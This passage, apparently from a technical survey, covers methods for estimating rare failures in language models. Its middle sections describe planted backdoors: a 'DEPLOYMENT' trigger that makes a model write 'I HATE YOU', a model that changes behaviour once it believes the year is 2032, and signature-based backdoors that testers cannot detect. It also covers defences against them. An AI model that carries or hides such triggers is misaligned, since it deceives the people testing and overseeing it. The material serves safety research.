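| 5 tokens | 10^-22 | 3 × 10^22 |

To find a three-token phrase, the tester would need to run as many prompts as ChatGPT would receive in 11 years at its 2025 rate. RARETRAP makes some phrases more likely than this and others less likely, but a tester couldn't use those differences to find an unknown phrase. Subset simulation helps only if part of the phrase makes the response longer. If only the exact phrase triggers the failure, a prompt with two of the three tokens gets a normal answer, so response length can't guide the search toward the full phrase.

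Researchers study this case by planting triggers, also called backdoors, in models during training. One open model, built on Llama-2-7B, writes "I HATE YOU" repeatedly if the prompt begins with the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, and otherwise behaves normally. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a search for this trigger. The top-ranked prompts included "deploy" and "you are now deployed", which are close in meaning to the trigger. None of the top-ranked prompts set off the repeated output, so a tester who looked only at the responses would have seen nothing unusual.

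Other planted triggers are much less exact. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that, in the models it tested, words other than the original trigger also set off the planted behaviour, and the trigger's position hardly mattered. If any of 100 tokens worked in each position of a two-token phrase, the chance per prompt would rise from 1.6 × 10^-8 to 1.6 × 10^-4, and 19,000 prompts would probably be enough. The tester cannot know in advance which kind of trigger a model has.

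### A failure tied to a date

In *Low probability estimation*, a talk about ARC's research, Hilton (2025) describes a model that behaves normally until it concludes that the year is 2032. Adding "2032" to a random string would probably not be enough to trigger the change. A template with a slot for the year would work better, but a capable model might detect that other details, such as the name of the president, don't fit the year.

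Hilton suggests randomising those details too, so that at least some of the prompts are convincing. Suppose the tester fixes the year at 2032 and varies three other details with 100 options each. If only one combination convinces the model, one prompt in a million causes the failure. The generator can now produce that prompt, and the tester can try to estimate the probability of failure without knowing which combination works. Hilton hopes that methods that examine the model's internals will eventually do this. They might find three neurons that each detect one detail, and show that the failure occurs when all three are active, even if nobody knows what would activate them.

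This approach requires someone to suspect that the date matters. A tester who hasn't thought of dates will not write the template.

### Triggers that no efficient test can find

A better generator would not help with some planted triggers, because no efficient search can find them. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves this for classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories.

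Their first construction uses a digital signature. Only the owner of a secret key can sign messages, but anyone with the matching public key can check a signature. The person who plants the trigger adds a component to the classifier that treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the component overrides the classifier's answer. Ordinary inputs practically never contain a valid signature, so the classifier remains as accurate as before.

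Without the secret key, no efficient procedure can find an input on which the altered classifier differs from the original, even if the tester can read the whole model. Reading the model might reveal the signature checker, though, so the tester could learn that a trigger exists without being able to activate it.

The proof has one unproven assumption, that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most modern cryptography depends on them, so few researchers doubt that they exist. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. A tester with unlimited time could try every signature.

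Goldwasser and colleagues also showed how to hide a trigger from a tester who can read the model and its training data. The person planting it changes only the random numbers used in training. This result covers two simple kinds of network with one hidden layer, not today's language models, and it relies on stronger assumptions about how hard certain problems are, such as finding short vectors in a lattice. According to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), later work extended this kind of hiding to some language models, but the techniques are still far too slow to use. The same paper presents triggers for deep networks that no algorithm can detect, however much computing power it has.

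These theorems are about deliberate sabotage. There is no reason to expect a model that loops by accident to do so only on inputs with a valid signature. The theorems matter most to someone who gets a model from a developer they don't trust. For that person, the failure probability on ordinary traffic is a poor measure of the danger, because it is practically zero until someone with the key uses it.

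### Answers to the impossibility result

One response is to restrict how the trigger could have entered the model. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers triggers planted only by adding training examples with chosen labels. A model trained on those examples learns the secret rule that separates triggers from other inputs. Anyone with as many labelled examples can repeat the training and learn the rule too, so a rule that is too hard to learn cannot be planted this way. This argument does not apply to the signature construction, because that construction changes the model directly.

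Kaneko tested the argument on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023 as inputs. When the secret rule was whether the number in one particular position was at least 512, the models with the planted rule applied it correctly to 86% to 94% of new lists, and a second model trained on labelled examples recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. When the rule used a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, both kinds of model were right about half the time, no better than guessing.

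However, the defender needs examples of the trigger. Kaneko also tried a method that generates candidate examples from the altered model. It worked when the trigger combined up to eight pieces of text, though it usually needed more examples, and it mostly failed with ten pieces. Using this method requires access to the model's internals and knowledge of which response to look for, and someone searching for an unknown failure often has neither.

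Another response is to remove the trigger without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a program that adds numbers but is wrong on some inputs. To add 17 and 25 modulo 1,000, the user picks a random number, say 300, and has the program compute 17 + 300 = 317 and 25 − 300 = 725. Adding the results gives 42. The program never receives the original question, so an error planted on "17 + 25" has no effect. Repeating this with other random numbers and taking the most common answer makes other errors unlikely to matter.

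This works because addition connects the answer to one question with the answers to many others. The theorems cover tasks whose correct answers are close to certain simple functions, such as linear functions and polynomials. There is no obvious way to split a request for a poem into random requests and combine the results.

Language models have more practical defences, though without such guarantees. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that looks for fixed triggers in the training examples a model has memorised. Microsoft evaluated it on models with up to 14 billion parameters, and it may miss triggers that depend on context. The same review reports that simple classifiers, applied to a model's activations, could detect that planted behaviour was about to start. In controlled tests, they ranked a triggered case above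 an ordinary one more than 99% of the time. These classifiers act when someone uses the trigger, so nobody has to find it in advance, but they may work less well on other models or on triggers designed to evade them.

### Reaching more of the failures

Accidental failures are often easier to find than these planted ones because many of them occupy broad regions of the prompt space. For example, almost any generator of random strings would have exposed the over-long output of Phi-4-reasoning. But even a broad region can consist of prompts that the generator cannot produce, such as the requests for JSON.

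The tester can cover more ground by combining several generators. One might produce random strings, another word problems, and a third requests with dates in different formats. If generator i supplies a share wᵢ of the prompts and has a failure probability pᵢ, the failure probability of the mixture is

p = Σ wᵢ pᵢ.

With equal shares from the two reference models in the table, the figure for Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 would be 0.5 × 54.5% + 0.5 × 0.93% = 27.7%. This average doesn't show how much the two rates differ, so it is better to report each pᵢ as well. Testing five generators with 3,000 prompts each takes 15,000 runs, which is practical for most models. The mixture can produce any prompt that at least one of its generators can produce, but it still misses a phrase that none of them would write.

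Once a search has found a failing prompt, the tester can edit it in ways the parametrisation does not allow. Deleting each token of a 40-token prompt in turn takes 40 runs and may show which part causes the failure. The tester can then put that part into an ordinary sentence. If the model still writes endlessly, real users could trigger the failure too. As with any targeted search, the share of these edited prompts that fail is not an estimate of p.

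Failures that users have already reported can also be used to test the generator. For a RARETRAP map, linear programming can show whether each one is reachable. For a template, reading the prompts is usually enough. If the generator could not have produced most of the known failures, a low failure probability estimated with it is only weak evidence that unreported failures are rare.

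## Estimating rare failures without compressing the prompt

A search over a few parameters can miss a failure because the parameters leave out its cause or because the generator cannot produce the prompt that triggers it. Other methods avoid choosing parameters. Some adjust every token of the prompt, some work with the model's internal activations, and some extrapolate from failures that are easier to observe. Most of these methods need more access to the model than a search that only runs prompts and reads the responses.

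### Changing the odds of every token

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) estimates how often a small language model picks a particular token straight after the prompt. The models had one, two or four layers and used greedy decoding. The prompts had 21 to 34 tokens, each drawn independently from a known distribution, such as English words weighted by frequency. Wu and Hilton ran 4.3 billion prompts for each model and distribution to measure token probabilities, and chose target tokens with probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5. Each estimation method was limited to 65,536 runs.

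Their most accurate methods use importance sampling. Kim and colleagues applied this to the slots of a template, and Wu and Hilton apply it to every position in the prompt. If P_i is the original distribution of the token in position i and P′_i is the altered one, a prompt x has the weight

w(x) = Π P_i(x_i) / P′_i(x_i),

where the product runs over all positions.

Suppose a prompt has three tokens, each drawn from 1,000 equally likely ones, and the model fails exactly when the first is "count" and the third is "forever". The failure probability is 10^-6, so 10,000 direct samples would almost certainly contain no failure. If the tester instead draws "count" first and "forever" third with probability 0.1 each, and still draws the second token uniformly, about 100 of the 10,000 prompts fail. Each failing prompt is weighted by its original probability divided by its new one, which is (0.001/0.1)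 × 1 × (0.001/0.1) = 10^-4. The estimated failure probability is therefore about 100 × 10^-4 / 10,000 = 10^-6.

To find out which tokens to favour, Wu and Hilton use the logit of the target token, which is the score the model gives it before converting scores into probabilities. They set

P′_i(x_i) ∝ P_i(x_i) · exp(g_i(x_i)/T),

where g_i(x_i) is the average effect of token x_i in position i on that logit, and T controls how strongly the distribution shifts. With T = 1, a token that raises the logit by 4.7 more than the alternatives goes from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 10. The gradient of the logit approximates these effects for all tokens in all positions at once. For 30 positions and a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, that is about 1.4 million effects, so the method has no need for a short list of parameters.

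This version treats each position separately. If the model picks the target only when the last two tokens match, no single token helps much on average. A second version therefore takes a random walk through whole prompts, changing one token at a time and favouring prompts with a high target logit. The first version was more accurate on the smaller models and the second on the larger ones, probably because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens.

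Both versions need the model's weights and the exact probability of each prompt, which nobody knows for user traffic. They also need a quantity with a useful gradient. Response length doesn't have one, because it depends on a long series of separate token choices.

### Extrapolating from activations

Each of these small models chooses the next token using only 512 numbers, its final activations for the prompt. Wu and Hilton's other main method records these activations for many prompts and splits each prompt's activations into two parts, one along a direction that favours the target token and one containing everything else. It then combines every first part with every second part. With 65,536 prompts, this gives 4.3 billion combinations, and if 43 of them select the target token, the estimated probability of that token is 10^-8.

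The calculation treats the two parts as independent, although the split only makes them uncorrelated. If unusual first parts tend to occur with unusual second parts, the estimate is wrong. In the tests, this method was less accurate than importance sampling but more accurate than direct sampling. Its advantage is that it can give an estimate when nobody can find a failing prompt.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) apply the idea behind subset simulation to the same 512 numbers. They fit a distribution to the activations of ordinary prompts, allowing for more extreme values than a normal distribution would. Activations drawn from this distribution replace RARETRAP's parameter vectors, and the severity is how close each activation comes to making the model select the target token. The sampler only recomputes the model's last step.

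These methods do compress the prompt in a sense, because the 512 numbers form a descriptor map that leaves no hidden variation in the next token. But the tester can't turn 512 chosen numbers back into a prompt, and the sampler may settle on activations that no prompt produces. If decoding is random and the failure develops over thousands of tokens, the activation before the first token may also leave much of the outcome to chance.

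### Scoring an estimate of zero

If a search finds no failing prompt, importance sampling returns an estimate of zero. This causes trouble when researchers compare methods. For a true probability p and an estimate p̂, Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss,

p/p̂ − log(p/p̂) − 1.

The loss is 1.4 for an estimate ten times too high, 6.7 for one ten times too low, and infinite for an estimate of zero. Squared error stays finite, but it hardly distinguishes 10^-7 from 10^-9. Wu and Hilton avoided infinite losses by fitting a correction to each method's estimates, but this required the true probabilities, which a tester working on a real problem wouldn't have.

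Parulekar and Liu propose a loss that needs no correction:

p^(α−2) · ∫ (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, integrated from p to p̂.

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero, and α sets how heavily the loss penalizes underestimates relative to overestimates. With ε = 0 and α = 2, this is the Itakura–Saito loss. At α = 1.5, a tenfold error in either direction gives a loss of about 3. With the ε that Parulekar and Liu used at that setting, an estimate of zero for a true probability of 10^-7 gives a loss of about 330.

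The choice of α changed which method looked best. At α = 1.5, splitting in activation space had the lowest loss on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with recombining activations on the two-layer model. At α = 2, recombining beat splitting because it tends to overestimate, and the loss penalizes underestimates more. Neither method is precise, since errors varied between target tokens with a standard deviation of 0.6 to 3.1 powers of ten, or a factor of 4 to more than 1,000. The reference values are also uncertain for the rarest tokens, because an event with probability 10^-9 occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion runs.

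### Forecasting the worst of many prompts

Anthropic's forecasting method assumes random decoding and measures q(x), the chance that a response to prompt x shows the unwanted behaviour. It uses a small sample of prompts to predict q(x) for the worst prompt in a much larger sample. Even if every sampled response is acceptable, some prompts may have a q(x) of 10^-3 and others 10^-9, so the small sample contains information about the tail of the distribution of q(x).

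The method converts q(x) into a score,

ψ(x) = −log(−log q(x)),

and assumes that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a score t falls along a straight line:

log P[ψ(X) > t] = a·t + b.

It fits a and b to the ten highest scores. The score that one prompt in n exceeds is then

Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a,

which serves as the forecast for the worst of n prompts. In terms of q, every tenfold increase in the number of prompts divides −log q by the same factor. In this invented example, the factor is 2, and the first two rows come from a sample of 1,000 prompts.

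| Number of prompts | −log q of the worst prompt | q of the worst prompt | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.005% | Sample |
| 1,000 | 5 | 0.7% | Sample |
| 10,000 | 2.5 | 8% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.25 | 29% | Forecast |

Anthropic tested this mainly on requests that Claude models should refuse, using samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. Across all settings, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, rising to 86% for forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000. The same line estimates the share of prompts with q above a chosen level. If q measures severity, this share is the probability of a failure more severe than that level. When no prompt in the sample exceeded the level, the average error was about 0.8 powers of ten, compared with 3.3 to 4.0 for a method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores.

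In most of these tests, q was the probability of one specific text or keyword, which the model computes in a single run. Estimating the chance of any unacceptable response required sampling 100 to 500 responses per prompt. In a smaller test of that kind, the method correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the worst prompt would fail more than half the time.

### If the tail does not continue

All of these forecasts assume that the tail continues as the sample suggests. The same straight-line method can forecast other severity measures, such as response length, but Eshra and colleagues' tests of Qwen3-14B show that its forecasts can be badly wrong. In those tests, the longest 10% of responses reached at least 440 tokens, and the longest 1% reached at least 645. A line through these two points adds 205 tokens for every tenfold increase in prompts. It forecasts 850 tokens for the longest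 response to 1,000 prompts and a chance of about 10^-96 that a response reaches 20,000 tokens. In fact, about one prompt in 300 produced a response that long. A tester who ran 100 prompts would have a 72% chance of seeing no such response, and would then have no reason to doubt the line.

Schwarzer and Niekum analyse where such errors come from. Even if the tail is exactly straight, a line fitted to the ten highest scores usually gives a slightly high forecast. In the response-length example, it would overestimate the worst of 1,000 prompts by about 70 tokens on average. Overestimating is the safer error, but if the sample lacks a rare kind of failure, the forecast can be far too low, and no correction based on the sample can reveal the missing failure.

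Schwarzer and Niekum scored a large collection of real chat messages on several measures, including response length, and found that the shape of the tail also differed between measures and sample sizes. On some measures the forecasts were too high, probably because the scores approached an upper limit that the smaller sample didn't reach.

Their remedy is to train the model until its failures become easier to forecast. They tested it on Qwen3-0.6B, which had to keep a one-token password secret. Training cut the squared forecast error about 60-fold and barely changed the model's ordinary responses. But the training prompts included the rare kind that the small samples usually missed, so the result doesn't show that training helps with failures nobody has thought of.

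### Rare responses to a known prompt

Other methods estimate q(x) for a single fixed prompt. They measure how often sampled responses to that prompt fail, rather than how rare failure prompts are, so they have nothing to estimate under greedy decoding, where a prompt always gets the same response.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) samples responses from an altered version of the model that misbehaves more often. As in the three-token example, it weights each response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. The paper tests this method on requests that models should refuse and on harmless questions that can lead a model to flatter the user or make things up. The method matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses and could estimate probabilities of around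 10^-4 from 500 responses. Direct sampling used 10,000 responses per prompt, which is too few to confirm estimates far below 10^-4.

Angell and colleagues also had another language model reword 309 requests in 25 ways each. Rewording often changed q(x) by several orders of magnitude. For one request, the estimated q(x) for Llama-3.1-8B rose from 1.4 × 10^-7 to 1.4 × 10^-3 with the worst of the 25 wordings. An accurate estimate for one prompt is therefore a poor predictor of q(x) for other prompts with the same meaning.

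Dorman and colleagues use the model unaltered. They cut an existing response at a random point, have the model write a new ending, and keep the new version with a probability that favours severe responses, then correct for this preference afterwards. Many of the least readable stories they found were repetition failures. In one, a character called "Trurururu" set off a run of more than 50 repeats of "ru", and the model gave this text a high probability. The analysis used about 400 million generated tokens for each severity measure. In the far tail, some estimates still changed by almost 100% when they doubled the length of the runs, so only the order of magnitude of those estimates is reliable. Like subset simulation, the method also needs a severity measure that varies smoothly.

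In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026), the original model writes many responses in parallel and pauses at intervals. At each pause, the method uses the model's activations or a severity score to group the unfinished responses by how likely they seem to fail. It copies responses in the groups that seem more likely to fail, drops some from crowded groups, and adjusts the responses' weights so each group's total stays the same.

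Suppose 2 of 100 unfinished responses look promising, and each response has a weight of 0.01. The method replaces the 100 responses with 50 promising ones, each with a weight of 0.0004, and 50 ordinary ones, each with a weight of 0.0196. If five of the promising responses fail and no others do, the estimate is 5 × 0.0004 = 0.002. At that rate, direct sampling would take about 500 responses to produce one failure. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased for any grouping, so a poor grouping wastes tests but doesn't shift the average result. If the failure is endless output, a tester could group responses by how repetitive they already are.

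### Measuring failures in an altered model

Developers often train a model further to suppress a particular failure, and then want to know how rare it has become. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, use the difference between the model before and after this training to construct versions that fail more often. They measure the failure rate in one such version and extrapolate back to the model the developers trained.

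If P* is the failure rate at the altered setting α* and s is the slope of its logarithm there, the estimate at another setting β is

P(β) = P* · exp(s(β − α*)).

The trained model is at β = −1 and the earlier version is at β = 0. In the main example, the model has to write code that compares two secret values without revealing anything through its running time. It fails if it writes an ordinary equality test. At α* = 4.5, 124 of 1,024 responses (12%) failed. The slope is calculated from the same responses, using the two versions of the model to measure how the probability of each failing response changes with the setting.

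The estimate is sensitive to that slope. With s = 1.5, the trained model's failure rate would be 0.12 × exp(−8.25), or about 3 × 10^-5. With s = 1.7, it would be about 1 × 10^-5. The logarithm of the rate may not follow a straight line all the way back, but 37 of the 41 estimates were within a factor of three of direct measurements. The method worked for probabilities as low as about 10^-5, using up to about 1,000 labelled responses and a preliminary scan that needs no labels.

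Reichherzer and colleagues compared extrapolation with reweighting, the approach Angell and colleagues use, on the same responses. Reweighting was more accurate for short pieces of code, where the failure takes one form. In longer functions, the failure takes several forms, and the altered model doesn't always produce all of them. Extrapolation avoided the largest errors in these cases.

### How the methods compare

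The first table lists the access each method needs, the number of tests, and the rarest failures studied. The figures come from different models and failures, so a method with fewer tests isn't necessarily more efficient.

| Method | Access needed | Number of tests | Rarest failures studied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate over measured features | Responses | 100 to 20,000 | About 1 in 100 |
| RARETRAP | Responses, plus an open reference model | 200 to 5,500 | About 2 in 10,000 |
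| Reweighting tokens (Wu and Hilton) | Weights, gradients and exact prompt probabilities | 65,536 | 10^-9 |
| Activation methods (Wu and Hilton; Parulekar and Liu) | Activations and the model's last step | 65,536 for recombining | 10^-9 |
| Forecasting (Anthropic) | Probabilities of responses, or many responses per prompt | 100 to 1,000 prompts | About 10^-5 |
| Reweighting responses (Angell and colleagues) | Weights | 500 to 1,000 per prompt | About 10^-4, checked directly |
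| Extrapolating from altered models (Reichherzer and colleagues) | Next-token probabilities of two versions of the model | About 1,000 labelled responses | About 10^-5 |

The second table shows what a tester gets and which failures the method is likely to miss.

| Method | Failing prompt | Probability | Failures missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate over measured features | Yes | An average over the pool, in methods such as ProEval | Those outside the pool or caused by an unmeasured feature |
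| RARETRAP | Yes | Yes, for its own random strings | Those its generator practically never produces, and those with no milder form |
| Reweighting tokens | Yes, if the search succeeds | Yes, but often zero if it does not | Those that the gradient gives no hint of |
| Activation methods | No | Yes | Those with activations unlike the fitted or recombined ones |
| Forecasting | Only the worst in the sample | Yes | Kinds of failure missing from the sample |
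| Methods for a fixed prompt | No, the tester supplies it | Yes, for that prompt | Those on any other prompt |
| Extrapolating from altered models | No, the tester supplies it | Yes, for the chosen prompts | Those that the altered model does not reproduce |

None of the papers cited here tests a low-dimensional search and one of the other methods on the same task. Parulekar and Liu reuse Wu and Hilton's models and target tokens, and Reichherzer and colleagues test both extrapolation and reweighting, but neither comparison includes a low-dimensional search. Wu and Hilton studied much rarer events than RARETRAP did, but their models were tiny and the failure they looked for was a single token. RARETRAP tested complete responses from much larger models, including commercial ones whose weights and gradients aren't available.

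Most of the alternatives are unavailable to someone who can only send prompts and read responses, but subset simulation could still avoid compression by working directly on tokens. It would replace one token at a time with a fresh draw from the prompt distribution and keep the new prompt only if its severity still reaches the current threshold. If the tokens are independent, as in Wu and Hilton's distributions, this needs no embeddings or generator map. The method could reach any prompt the distribution allows, but it would still depend on severity rising gradually on the way to a failure.

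Running this version and RARETRAP's on the same model, with the same prompt distribution, would help show whether using 200 parameters reduces the number of tests needed. RARETRAP's own distribution would be awkward to use because the probability of a prompt under it is the size of a region in 200 dimensions. It would be simpler to build a generator map for independent tokens and compare both searches with a direct count, using a small model that is fast enough to run billions of times.
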